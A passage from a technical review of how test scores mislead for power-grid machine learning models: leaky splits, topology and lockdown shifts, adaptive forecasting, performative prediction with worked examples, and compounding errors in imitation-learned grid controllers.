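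A leaky split can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compared six models of a ship's fuel use, from two families, on second-by-second data. Testing on the last 20% of the voyage records instead of a random 20% reversed the ranking of the two families. On the random splits, every model's test score was close to its training score, which developers often take as a sign that a model will generalise. Repeating the random split ten times couldn't reveal the problem, because every repeat had the same leak.

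When simulated training and test cases come from the same sampling program, they share its assumptions. Many programs scale all loads up or down together, but on the real grid, Li and colleagues found loads that peaked at almost every time of day. They trained a neural network for AC-OPF on loads scaled in three different ways and tested it on more realistic patterns. Scaling all loads by a common factor led to the largest constraint violations. Scaling them in groups that matched the realistic patterns reduced the violations, but scaling each load independently reduced them most, because the training cases were more varied, even though they were less realistic.

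Developers also remove or alter cases that have no feasible solution. ML-OPF-Bench includes only cases that its solver could solve, and Arowolo and colleagues moved each sampled operating point to a feasible one before simulating faults. Both steps are reasonable because a case without a solution has no correct answer to learn. But they leave out of the test set any situation in which the grid can't meet demand within its limits, which may be when operators most need help. Developers can at least report how many cases they removed or altered.

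### The same model on familiar and new topologies

In *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems*, Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested graph neural networks trained on intact grids on grids with one line disconnected. In *Exploring extrapolation of machine learning models for power system time domain simulation*, Arowolo, Stiasny and Cremer (2025) trained a neural network to predict how generators on a nine-bus grid move in the two seconds after a disturbance. The table compares each model's error on new cases similar to its training data with its error on cases that differ from that data.

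| Task and unfamiliar condition | Error measure | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power flow on 14 buses, one line out | mean squared error | 0.051 | 1.467 |
| Power flow on 118 buses, one line out | mean squared error | 0.363 | 8.293 |
| Generator movement, larger power changes | largest rotor-angle error | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Generator movement, other lines out | largest rotor-angle error | 0.01 | 4.14 |

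The power-flow errors rose 29-fold and 23-fold, but these are squared errors, so the typical error grew about fivefold. The models' ranking also changed. On the intact 118-bus grid, a small residual network had the lowest error of the five models, 0.113. With a line out, its error was 7.897, nearly twice that of a graph neural network whose error on the intact grid was 0.184.

Including outages in 1% of the training cases cut the error on the 14-bus grid from 1.467 to 0.141, and including them in 10% cut it to 0.078. The grid has only about 20 lines, so 100 random outages would cover nearly all of them. The result is therefore stronger evidence that training on more topologies helps than that a model can handle topologies it hasn't seen.

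In the generator study, a neural network was trained on outages of four lines and tested on outages of two others, where its largest error rose several hundredfold. When the unfamiliar cases were instead larger cuts in generator output than any in training, the error rose only fivefold. A new outage may resemble none of the earlier ones, whereas a 60% cut in output resembles a 50% cut. The model for line outages also had the lowest error of all on familiar cases, so its test score did not indicate how poorly it would perform on new outages.

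Arowolo and colleagues reduced the error on new outages about a hundredfold by adding 100 simulated examples of them and training a little longer. In practice, an operator would have to know beforehand which outages to simulate. The experiment also covered only disturbances after which the grid remained stable, which worry operators less than those that make it unstable.

### The lockdowns of 2020 and a winter storm

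In spring 2020, COVID-19 lockdowns changed electricity demand within days, while the weather and the calendar followed their usual patterns. For most forecasting models this was a concept shift, because the same inputs now corresponded to a different demand. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) compares published day-ahead forecasts from April 2019 and April 2020. California's forecasts were 1.28% too high in 2019 and 5.39% too high in 2020. Germany's went from 3.51% too low to 2.49% too high.

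Germany's forecasts had previously tended to be too low, which offset part of the effect of the fall in demand. Its error therefore became smaller, and a score that ignores the sign would have improved, even though the forecasts had moved by 6 percentage points relative to demand, compared with about 4 in California.

*Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) was a broader assessment, covering seven US electricity markets, and found less disruption. The mean absolute percentage error of day-ahead demand forecasts averaged 3.1% in April 2020, compared with 2.6% a year earlier. By July it was 2.4%, slightly lower than in July 2019. The paper described the overall impact as "rather limited".

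Results differed widely between the regions in this average. In the Midwest, the April error rose from 1.3% to 3.0%, and California's error peaked at 6.0% in May, up from 2.7%. New York's forecasts were more accurate than the year before in all five months. Ruan and colleagues put California's April MAPE at 3.9%. That figure can't cover the same hours as an average over-forecast of 5.39%, because a MAPE is never smaller than the average percentage bias. A likely reason is that Chen and colleagues used randomly selected days.

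Published forecasts also include corrections by staff, and by April operators had already adjusted their forecasts by hand. The small average effect in the United States therefore shows that operators and models together coped fairly well, but it is weaker evidence of how the models performed alone. Most of the errors were also over-forecasts, which usually cost less than under-forecasts.

A winter storm can cause forecasts to underestimate demand, which is the more expensive kind of error. When Winter Storm Elliott hit the eastern United States in December 2022, several grid operators forecast too little demand, according to the joint inquiry by NERC and FERC, the federal energy regulator. Many power plants failed in the cold at the same time. A developer can't tell from the size of a forecast error how much of it came from the demand model and how much from the weather forecast, but can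 separate the two by rerunning the model with the temperatures that actually occurred.

### Forecasts that adapt after a change

A French study shows how far a model without manual corrections can drift and how much adaptation helps. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, started with a generalised additive model, the main forecasting tool of the French utility EDF. It adds up separate curves for the effects of temperature, time of year, recent demand and so on. They fitted the curves to data from 2012 to August 2019 and then gave each one an adjustable weight:

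ŷ = θ₀ + θ₁f₁(x₁) + θ₂f₂(x₂) + …

A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking quantities that change over time, updates the weights in three steps:

1. It forecasts demand with the current weights.
2. When the actual demand y arrives, it calculates the error y − ŷ.
3. It changes the weights by K(y − ŷ), where K sets how strongly each weight responds.

K is large when the weights are uncertain and small when demand is naturally noisy. If K is too large, the forecast follows random fluctuations, and if it is too small, the forecast adapts too slowly. The version of the filter with a break sharply raised the uncertainty in the weights on the day the lockdown began. Each half-hour of the day had its own model, so each set of weights changed only once a day.

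The table gives the MAPE of several versions. The mixtures combine many forecasts and give more weight to those that have recently done well.

| Forecast | September 2019 to mid-March 2020 | First month of lockdown | Mid-April to early June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with a break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
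| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Mixture without the Saturday forecast | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Mixture with the Saturday forecast | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The standard model's error more than tripled in the first month, and even the best mixture's error roughly doubled. The filter with a break cut the standard model's error by 2.1 percentage points, but nearly half of that reduction came from knowing the date of the change. That date is public for a lockdown, but a gradual change such as the spread of rooftop solar has no public starting date.

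The Saturday forecast was the least accurate in the table, yet adding it to the mixture reduced the first month's error from 3.01% to 2.54%. It was too low and most of the others were too high, so their errors partly cancelled.

Because Italy had locked down a week earlier, Obst and colleagues also applied the change in Italian demand to the French model. This reduced its RMSE on the first two days from 3,005 MW to 1,984 MW, when there was little French data to learn from. But Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the adjusted model's MAPE was 6.09%, about twice that of the standard model.

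All of these results are retrospective, and the models used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts. Errors in live use would probably have been somewhat higher.

Another approach is to add the missing input. Chen and colleagues gave neural networks data from Apple and Google on people's movements, which fell along with demand. They trained the networks on several regions together because each region had only a few months of relevant data, and reported forecasts more than three times as accurate as conventional ones. Movement data helps only with changes that affect movement, so it would be little use for detecting a new data centre.

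### Faults missing from the training data

Actual demand is known soon after a forecast is made, so a demand forecasting model can learn from its errors. Most of the faults that a security classifier assesses never happen, so its predictions can rarely be checked against real outcomes, and new labels have to come from simulation.

In a July 2026 study, Arowolo and colleagues tested whether a tabular foundation model could work with very few labelled examples. The model is a neural network that its developers trained once, on 100 million synthetic datasets. A user gives it labelled examples along with new cases, and it labels the new cases without retraining. The study covered 22 faults on a simulated 68-bus grid.

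| Test | Balanced accuracy | Recall for insecure cases |
|---|---|---|
| Faults included in the examples | 93.5% | 90.1% |
| New fault, with 10 examples of it | 87.3% | 83.6% |
| Fault at a new location, with 10 examples of it | 80.0% | 78.2% |

The share of insecure cases that the model missed rose from about 10% to 22%. Some of the increase may come from differences in the set-up, since the model had 26,400 examples in the first test and about 10,000 in the other two.

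The difference between the two tests on new faults is another case of test data that resemble the training data. Of the 22 faults, 20 share a bus with at least one other. When the researchers left out a single fault, the examples usually still contained a fault at the same bus that differed only in which line tripped afterwards. For instance, the two faults at bus 25 each left the grid stable in 30% of cases. In the harder and more informative test, the researchers left out every fault at a bus. Without examples from the new location, the foundation model did only slightly better than a graph neural network.

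Arowolo and colleagues suggest that ten examples help because they indicate how often the new fault causes instability. That estimate is rough, with a standard error of 16 percentage points if the true share is 50% and the ten cases are random. But ten simulations on this grid take only about two seconds. An operator who knows that a fault is missing can simulate it, and the researchers advise operators to check the model's answers in any case.

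### Holding out whole conditions

A developer can estimate the effect of these shifts before deployment by leaving whole conditions out of training, instead of individual cases:

- Events: leave out every hour and place that a storm affected, train on the rest, and repeat for each storm.
- Seasons: train on the data up to a given date and test on the season that follows.
- Topologies: leave out every case in which a particular line is out of service, including cases with other outages as well. For security assessment, also leave out every fault at a given bus.
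- Load levels: leave out the hours with the highest demand, or the simulated cases with the heaviest flows, and test on those.

Evaluators should report the score for each held-out condition separately, next to that of a simple baseline. An average over 20 mild weeks and one storm can hide poor performance during the storm. The random-split score is still useful for comparison, because a large gap between it and the held-out scores shows that the model depends on familiar conditions.

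The test should also retrain the model on the schedule planned for service. Testing one fixed version for a year would not fairly test models such as ERCOT's, which are retrained each day on the last ten days of data. For these models, the test should move through the year one day at a time and retrain at each step. This would also expose a weakness of short training windows, because ten days of data include a cold spell only if one has just occurred.

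Holding out whole conditions, such as storms or topologies, leaves fewer independent test cases. Essus and colleagues had several years of data but only 28 dates with widespread outages, and some of those may belong to the same storm. Even if a model passed on all 28, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate for future events would be about 10%. There are also too many possible topologies to test them all. A grid with 17,000 lines has about 144 million pairs of lines that could be out at once.

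Held-out tests are also limited to conditions that have already occurred or that a developer has thought to simulate. Testing the standard model on any week of the French data from 2012 to 2019 would not have shown how it would perform in a lockdown. For such conditions, an operator has to rely on alarms that detect drift in service and on a conventional method that staff can still use.

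## Predictions that change the outcome

The fifth assumption behind a test score is that the model's output does not affect the outcome it predicts. When people act on an operator's published forecast, as with NESO's notice of a supply shortfall, the forecast helps cause the outcome. A lockdown or a new data centre, by contrast, changes demand regardless of the forecast.

Economists discussed this problem long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast ŷ. If the possible outcomes are bounded and R is continuous, at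 least one forecast satisfies ŷ = R(ŷ), though finding it is a separate problem.

### Performative risk

Let θ be a model's parameters, z = (x, y) an input with its outcome, and ℓ(θ; z) the model's error on it. The usual test score estimates the average error on a fixed distribution of data D:

Risk(θ, D) = the average of ℓ(θ; z) over z drawn from D

In performative prediction the data depend on the model in use. D(θ) is the distribution that arises once θ is deployed, and the performative risk is the model's average error on that distribution:

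PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A developer normally has only data from the period when some earlier model φ was in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk accordingly:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [ Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)) ]

The first term is the offline score. The term in brackets is the change in error that the model causes by changing the data, and stored data alone are not enough to determine it.

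Suppose demand on a small grid peaks at 1,000 MW on a hot day, and the operator has never published a forecast. When it starts publishing one, large users cut their demand by 0.5 MW for each MW by which the forecast exceeds 900 MW. A forecast of 1,000 MW has no error on the old data, but publishing it reduces demand to 950 MW, so its error after publication, or performative risk, is 50 MW. A forecast of 967 MW has an error of 33 MW on the old data but almost none once published. Offline scoring therefore favors the 1,000 MW forecast, although the 967 MW forecast is more accurate in deployment.

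### Retraining on the last outcome

The obvious response is to retrain the model on the new data. In the simplest version, the operator publishes the last outcome as the next forecast. The table shows what happens over five similar days if users cut 0.5 MW or 1.2 MW for each MW above 900.

| Day | Forecast (0.5 MW response) | Demand | Forecast (1.2 MW response) | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 MW | 950 MW | 1,000 MW | 880 MW |
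| 2 | 950 MW | 975 MW | 880 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 3 | 975 MW | 963 MW | 1,000 MW | 880 MW |
| 4 | 963 MW | 969 MW | 880 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 5 | 969 MW | 966 MW | 1,000 MW | 880 MW |

With the weaker response, the forecast settles at about 967 MW, which solves f = 1,000 − 0.5(f − 900). With the stronger response, a forecast of about 945 MW would also be accurate, but retraining never reaches it. Each new forecast matches the latest data perfectly but then misses by 120 MW.

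Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a general condition for retraining to converge:

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can move when the parameters change by one unit, γ measures how sharply the error curve bends around its minimum, and β measures how strongly the slope of that curve changes when the data change. When the model forecasts a single number and is scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition means that one extra megawatt in the forecast must change demand by less than one megawatt. If each extra megawatt in the forecast changes demand by 0.5 MW, the gap between the forecast and its final value halves each day.

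A smaller correction can help when this condition fails. If the operator publishes the average of the last forecast and the last outcome, successive forecasts in the 1.2 MW case are 1,000, 940, 946 and 945 MW.

An accurate forecast may not exist if electricity users respond to forecasts all at once. Suppose demand would normally be 1,000 MW, but 100 MW of industrial load shuts down whenever the forecast exceeds 950 MW. Demand is then 900 MW if the published forecast is above 950 MW and 1,000 MW otherwise, so every possible forecast is wrong by at least 50 MW.

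### Stable and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that it causes. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error after its own deployment:

θ_stable minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_stable))

θ_optimal minimises Risk(θ, D(θ))

In the example with a fixed response, 967 MW is both the forecast that retraining leads to and the forecast with the smallest error. The two can differ when the response is uncertain. Suppose that users ignore the forecast on half of all days, and on the other half cut demand by 1 MW for each MW the forecast is above 900 MW. The average response is still 0.5 MW per MW, and retraining on squared error still leads to 967 MW. Demand is then 1,000 or 933 MW, and the root mean square error is 33.3 MW. A forecast of 960 MW leads to a demand of 1,000 or 940 MW and an error of 31.6 MW. The error is smaller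 because a lower forecast causes a smaller response, which makes demand vary less.

When the operator publishes the better forecast of 960 MW, demand averages 970 MW, so the forecast looks biased. An engineer who corrected this bias would make the forecasts worse. Stability is easy to check with data from the deployment period, but checking optimality requires knowing what would happen under other models.

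A model can also have the lowest possible error and still be bad for the grid. If the grid can carry only 955 MW, the accurate forecast of 967 MW leads to an overload, while the inaccurate forecast of 1,000 MW prevents one because users respond by reducing demand to 950 MW. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call changing the data in this way "steering", as opposed to "learning". However, if an operator deliberately exaggerated forecasts, users might learn to ignore them.

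Cavraro, Bernstein and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Demand Response Under Stochastic, Price-Dependent User Behavior*, compared stable and optimal choices on a simulated distribution grid with 37 buses. The utility wanted to keep the total power below a limit, and could do so only by changing the price for groups of customers. Cavraro and colleagues tested four ways of setting the price:

- The stable price is the best one for the consumption that it causes. The calculation treats that consumption as fixed, so it ignores the fact that a higher price would reduce the load.
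- A second method calculates the optimal price from exact knowledge of how customers respond.
- A third does the same with a rough estimate of the response. It assumes a sensitivity of 1 for every group, although the simulated values range from 0 to 2.
- The fourth combines the rough estimate with feedback. The utility measures the power after each price change and adjusts the price again.

When background demand was constant, the stable price and the rough estimate both left the power far from the limit, while exact knowledge and feedback brought it close. The two methods that failed also had the lowest operating costs, so comparing costs alone would have favoured them. When demand varied through the day, the rough estimate cut consumption too much and became the most expensive method. Feedback still worked but cost slightly more than exact knowledge.

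### Forecasts that set the price

Prices can pass the effect of a forecast on to consumers who have never seen it. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, analysed a market in which households and businesses pay the current wholesale price:

1. The operator forecasts demand for the next interval, often by assuming that it will equal demand in the last one.
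2. It sets the price at the cost of producing one more unit at that level of demand.
3. Consumers see the price and adjust their consumption.
4. The operator uses the resulting demand for its next forecast.

Whether prices settle depends on two elasticities, the percentage changes in demand and supply that follow a 1% change in price. Suppose generators supply 0.5% more for each 1% rise in price, so meeting 1% more demand takes a 2% higher price. If consumers cut demand by 0.2% for each 1% rise, a price 10% too high reduces demand by 2%, the next price is 4% too low, the one after that is 1.6% too high, and the swings die out. If consumers cut demand by 0.6% instead, the swings grow from 10% to 12% and then 14.4%.

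Roozbehani and colleagues proved that the market is stable if demand is always less elastic than supply. Random changes in demand keep disturbing even a stable market, and the upper bound on the resulting volatility is proportional to 1/(1 − r), where r is the largest ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity. The bound is ten times as high at r = 0.95 as at r = 0.5, though actual volatility may be lower. The market can also be stable when r is above one. In one of their examples, it remains stable at r = 2 because part of the demand doesn't respond to price.

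Using more past data in the forecast didn't solve the problem. In simulations by Roozbehani and colleagues, forecasts that combined demand from several past intervals could keep the market stable near its equilibrium up to a ratio of about 3, but they could not stabilise it from every starting point once the ratio exceeded 1.05. The model leaves out line congestion and generator limits, and the researchers did not examine whether these would make the market more or less stable.

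### Peak charges and shared price forecasts

Some customers have a stronger reason to respond to a demand forecast. Texas has long based large customers' transmission charges on their consumption during the quarter-hour of peak grid demand in each month from June to September. Ontario divides a charge among its large customers according to their consumption in the five highest peak hours of the year. Customers learn only afterwards which intervals counted, so they rely on forecasts.

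Suppose a factory uses 20 MW and pays $60,000 a year for each MW of its average demand during four monthly peak intervals. Each interval accounts for $300,000 of the annual charge. If stopping production for an afternoon costs $15,000, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the afternoon will contain the monthly peak exceeds 5%. Many factories with similar costs would stop on the same afternoons, including some that turn out not to contain the peak.

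Customers' response to a forecast can also move the peak to a different hour. If the forecast is 1,000 MW at 5 pm and 980 MW at 6 pm, and customers cut 50 MW at 5 pm only, the peak comes at 6 pm. The forecast is then wrong about both the hour and the size of the peak, and customers have reduced their demand at the wrong time. The tariffs explain why customers would respond, but measuring how much they respond requires meter data.

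Batteries can have a similar effect on a price forecast. Suppose the price would be $200/MWh at 6 pm and $150 at 8 pm if no battery sold power, and each 100 MW of battery output lowers it by $10. A single 10 MW battery would lower the price by only $1, so its owner can safely test a forecasting model on recorded prices. But if 1,000 MW of batteries use the same forecast and all sell at 6 pm, the 6 pm price falls to $100, below the $150 at 8 pm. If the model learns from that day, they all sell at 8 pm the next day, and the 8 pm price falls to $50. Selling 750 MW at 6 pm and 250 MW at 8 pm would give $125 in both hours. A back-test for one battery can't reveal this problem, because the problem depends on how many other owners use the same model.

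### Warnings that remove their own evidence

A security warning is useful if it leads an operator to prevent the predicted event. The event then never appears in the records, so the warning can look like a false alarm.

Suppose that in one year 20 situations would have led to an overload. A model warns of 16 of them and also raises 10 false alarms. Operators act on all 26 warnings, and every action works. The model's true recall is 80% and its precision is 62%. But the records contain only the four overloads that the model missed and 26 warnings with no overload afterwards. Recall and precision calculated from these records would both be 0%.

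Retraining on the records would make things worse, because the new model would learn that the 16 most recognisable kinds of dangerous situation are harmless. It would stop warning about them, and the overloads would return.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes the same pattern in medicine. A hospital gives extra follow-up care to patients whom a model identifies as likely to be readmitted. If the care works, they are not readmitted and the prediction turns out wrong. The paper calls this a self-negating prediction, in contrast to a self-fulfilling one, such as a prediction of death that leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. Preventive warnings on a grid are mostly self-negating, so their measured accuracy tends to be too low.

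For N-1 security, an engineer can largely recover the missing labels by simulating whether the grid would have survived a given fault before the operator changed the dispatch. This requires a stored copy of the grid's state from before the change. Events that depend on people, such as a shortfall that generators prevented by offering extra power, are harder to reconstruct.

### RAND's simulations of many operators

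Organisations that act on the same grid can also change each other's outcomes without publishing forecasts. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues studied this in a RAND working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (2025). They adapted an existing game between generators, which choose how much to produce, and load aggregators, which choose how much to consume on behalf of groups of customers. All players face a large penalty if total production and consumption don't match.

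The players take turns at random. A player gives each possible action a a utility u(a), and chooses it with a probability proportional to

exp(T · u(a))

where a higher T makes the best action more likely. A player therefore sometimes makes a bad choice. Some players also lose their connection at random and have to repeat their last action.

Tapia and colleagues represented AI as a change to these rules, without a trained model or a forecast. They tested four advantages separately: a wider choice of actions, more frequent turns, a more reliable connection and a higher chance of choosing the best action. A player with the first advantage could consider every possible action, while other players could consider only those close to their current one. The researchers gave each advantage to between one and 12 players of each type, or to players of only one type, and ran 50 simulations of 1,000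 turns for each setting.

The worse outcome occurred only when the AI players had the wider choice of actions. With one or three of these players of each type, total welfare ended at around −15,000 on the model's scale, where the best value is close to zero. With six or more of each type, welfare rose faster at first, but in some runs it then fell to about −4.5 million and never recovered. More runs failed as the number of AI players increased.

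This happens because a player with a full range of actions can make a very large mistake. The next player may be unable to compensate, or may make another mistake. Players without AI could make only small mistakes, which helped to keep the grid stable. RAND's article about the study described their role less positively, emphasising that they struggled to respond to the AI players.

When everyone was limited to nearby actions, welfare settled at about −970,000, far better than in the failed runs but much worse than with a few AI players. In this model, letting a few players choose from a wider range of actions improved the result, but letting many do so made it fragile.

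The result is weak evidence about real grids. The failures begin with random mistakes built into the game, and a real AI system might make fewer of them. Because Tapia and colleagues changed one advantage at a time, they didn't establish whether players with both a wider choice and better judgement would cause the same failures. The model leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the original game's results. They describe their findings as suggestive. The simulations do show how an improvement that helps each player individually can make the whole system worse, which a test of one player at a time would miss.

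### Weak and slow responses

One objection is that most people don't respond to forecasts or prices strongly enough to matter. If users in the first example cut only 0.05 MW for each MW above 900, a forecast of 1,000 MW would produce 995 MW. That 0.5% error is smaller than ordinary forecast errors, and retraining would remove nearly all of it in one step. A slow response is also manageable if the model learns from new data faster than customers change their habits.

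Research on customers' behaviour partly supports the objection. Cavraro and colleagues note that households' responses to price are small, and that these responses are hard to measure because other factors also affect demand. Roozbehani and colleagues conclude that real-time prices won't seriously destabilise a grid if only a small share of consumers pays them.

Saez-Gallego and Morales (2016), in *Short-term Forecasting of Price-responsive Loads Using Inverse Optimization*, tested how much a forecaster gains by modelling how demand responds to price. They simulated 100 buildings with heat pumps and forecast their total demand an hour ahead. When each building had to maintain an exact temperature, demand hardly responded to price, and their method did no better than a standard time-series model. When temperatures could vary within a 2 °C band, its error was 32% lower. The response therefore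 matters more when the load is flexible, and batteries and automatic controls increase that flexibility.

Customers' average response can also be small even when they respond strongly on a few important days. Suppose they cut 50 MW on the ten days a year when a system peak is forecast, and on no other days. This adds only about 1.4 MW to the annual mean absolute error of the daily peak forecast, but on those ten days the operator may start an expensive plant that it doesn't need.

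The theory is much more developed than the measurements. Roozbehani and colleagues derive precise conditions for stability, as do Hardt and Mendler-Dünner. The studies by Cavraro, Tapia, Saez-Gallego and their colleagues are simulations in which formulas determine how customers or operators behave. Cavraro and colleagues used recorded household demand for part of their study but simulated the responses to price. None of these researchers measured how a forecast affects an operating grid. NESO's notice is a real case, but the published figures don't isolate its effect. The size of the effect in practice is therefore uncertain, and it probably differs a lot between households and large industrial users.

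### Measuring and correcting the effect

The easiest remedy is for the operator to record, for each forecast or warning, the model's inputs and output, the state of the grid beforehand, when the output was published, who received it and what they did. After a shortage notice, for example, the operator can record how much extra generation plants offered in response. Subtracting that amount from the final margin gives a fairer figure for scoring the original forecast. The correction is only approximate, because some plants might have made the same offers without the notice.

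Random publication gives a more reliable estimate. On comparable days, the operator decides by lot whether to publish the forecast, and then compares average demand on the two groups of days. If demand varies by about 30 MW between such days for other reasons, the difference between two groups of n days has a standard error of

30 · √(2/n) MW

With 18 days in each group this is 10 MW, enough to detect a 50 MW response. Measuring a 5 MW response with the same relative precision would take 1,800 days in each group. If customers make their own forecasts on days without an official one, the experiment measures only the effect of publication. An operator can't reasonably withhold security warnings, so this method suits forecasts of demand and price.

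The operator can stagger publication instead of withholding the forecast altogether. One random group of customers receives it at 2 pm and another at 4 pm, and the operator compares their consumption between those times. Staggering can also prevent everyone from responding at once. But both groups share the same grid and often the same price. If the first group's response lowers the price, the second group may consume more, which distorts the comparison.

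Once an operator has estimated how users respond to its forecast, it can calculate a forecast that allows for the response instead of approaching one through repeated errors. Suppose the operator in the first example believes that users cut 0.3 MW for each MW the forecast is above 900 MW, when the true figure is 0.5 MW. It would publish 977 MW and demand would be 962 MW, so even this poor estimate would reduce the error from 50 MW to 15 MW.

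A simulated response is less reliable for large changes than for small ones. Cavraro and colleagues assume that average consumption falls linearly as the price rises, which they consider reasonable only for small price changes. The model by Saez-Gallego and Morales can represent a nonlinear response, but it takes the price as given. An operator using it in a market like the one Roozbehani and colleagues describe would also have to model how the demand forecast affects the price.

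## Controllers whose errors carry forward

The sixth assumption behind a test score is that an error at one step does not worsen the next step. This assumption matters most for controllers, which are models that act on the grid repeatedly, such as those that switch lines and busbars to relieve overloads. Each action changes the grid state in which the controller must choose its next action.

Developers often train a controller to imitate an expert, which can be a person or a slow program that simulates every option. They record the expert's actions in many grid states and train the model to predict the action from the state. Accuracy is then the share of recorded test states in which the model chooses the expert's action. But those states all come from the expert's operation of the grid. A good expert rarely lets the grid get into serious trouble, so the records contain few examples of how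 to recover from a bad action.

### How mistakes compound

Suppose a controller disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the expert's states, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let J be the expected total cost over T steps. Ross and Bagnell proved a bound that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state as

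J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The square comes from the worst case. The chance that the first mistake happens at any given step is at most ε. That mistake may take the grid into states that the expert never visited, where the model has learned nothing useful, so every remaining step may cost 1. Adding up the steps that a mistake could ruin gives

ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2

which is never more than T²ε. With five-minute steps, a day has 288 of them. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the worst case is about 4.2 lost steps in a one-day run and 16.6 in a two-day run, so doubling the time quadruples the loss. If each mistake cost only its own step, the loss would be 0.03 steps a day and would merely double.

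Some problems do reach this quadratic growth, but many don't, because a controller can often recover. Ross and colleagues give a second bound:

J(model) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here u is the largest extra loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε is the error rate in the states the model itself visits. If the expert can reverse a bad switching action at the next step, u is small and the loss grows in proportion to T, but if the action blacks out the grid, u is as large as the number of steps left.

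### Training on the model's own mistakes

The second bound requires a low error rate in the model's own states, which the expert's records don't cover. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to collect the missing examples:

1. Record the expert and train a first model on the records.
2. Let the model control the system, and store the states it gets into.
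3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states, and add the answers to the training data.
4. Retrain on all the data collected so far, and repeat from step 2.
5. Keep the version that performs best in validation.

One test of DAgger used a racing game in which a kart could fall off the track. With plain imitation, more laps of expert driving didn't reduce the falls, because the expert's laps were nearly identical. The kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training with DAgger. The gain was much smaller in a handwriting test, where the model used its guess for one letter to help recognise the next. Accuracy rose only from 83.6% to 85.5%, probably because the previous letter was a small part of the input.

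DAgger needs an expert to label the many states the model visits. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when the expert is an optimisation program, it has to solve a new problem for each state. One of the grid experts described below takes 4.7 seconds per decision, so labelling 100,000 states would take about 130 hours on one processor. For a power grid, DAgger also needs a simulator in which the model can make mistakes during training.

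### When plain imitation is enough

Later theory has narrowed the gap between the two methods. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the data needed for plain imitation can also grow in proportion to T instead of T². This requires a training loss that penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability, an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, one set of parameters for all time steps, and a model that can copy the expert exactly. Under these conditions, DAgger and similar methods have no advantage without further assumptions. But this result concerns how much data a developer needs, and a given error rate on the expert's states can still correspond to a performance loss that grows in proportion to T².

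The problem is worse for controllers that set a quantity, such as a generator's output, instead of choosing from a list. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that their errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that seem well behaved. If each five-minute step enlarged a deviation by 5%, an error of 1 MW would reach about 10 MW after 48 steps, or four hours. Sufficiently varied expert data prevents this. Another remedy is to require stability during training, as *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) does for wind turbines that support a microgrid's frequency. Its constraints ensure that the frequency model stays stable with the neural network in control, whereas closely matching the expert's actions would not ensure this.

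### Fatal and harmless errors

Accuracy also treats all disagreements as equally bad. Suppose one action in 10,000 is fatal, meaning that it leads to a blackout, and the controller acts at each of the day's 288 steps. The share of days that fail is

1 − 0.9999²⁸⁸ ≈ 2.8%

Two controllers with very different accuracies can fail equally often. If every disagreement with the expert were fatal, a controller with an accuracy of 99.99% would fail on average once in 10,000 decisions. A controller with an accuracy of 76% would fail at the same rate if only one disagreement in 2,400 were fatal.

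Many disagreements between the model and the expert are harmless because several actions would relieve the same overload. Two commands can even have exactly the same effect. If the expert's command sets a substation to the arrangement it already has, a model that does nothing leaves the grid in the same state, but a comparison of the commands would count this as an error.

### Two experts on a 14-bus grid

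In an earlier study, *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024) measured both accuracy and operating performance on a small grid with 14 buses and 20 lines in Grid2Op, a simplified grid simulator. They divided 1,000 scenarios of 28 days into single days and reset the topology between days. A day failed if the grid could no longer carry enough power to its loads.

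De Jong and colleagues wrote two expert programs, which act only when a line exceeds 97% of its limit. The greedy expert simulates every possible action and picks the one that keeps the highest line loading as low as possible. The N-1 expert picks the action that would leave the grid in the best condition if another line were lost. The training data combined the N-1 expert's decisions on the intact grid with the greedy expert's decisions on grids with one of six lines out. The researchers left out days on which the expert failed, and trained five neural networks on 196,477 decisions.

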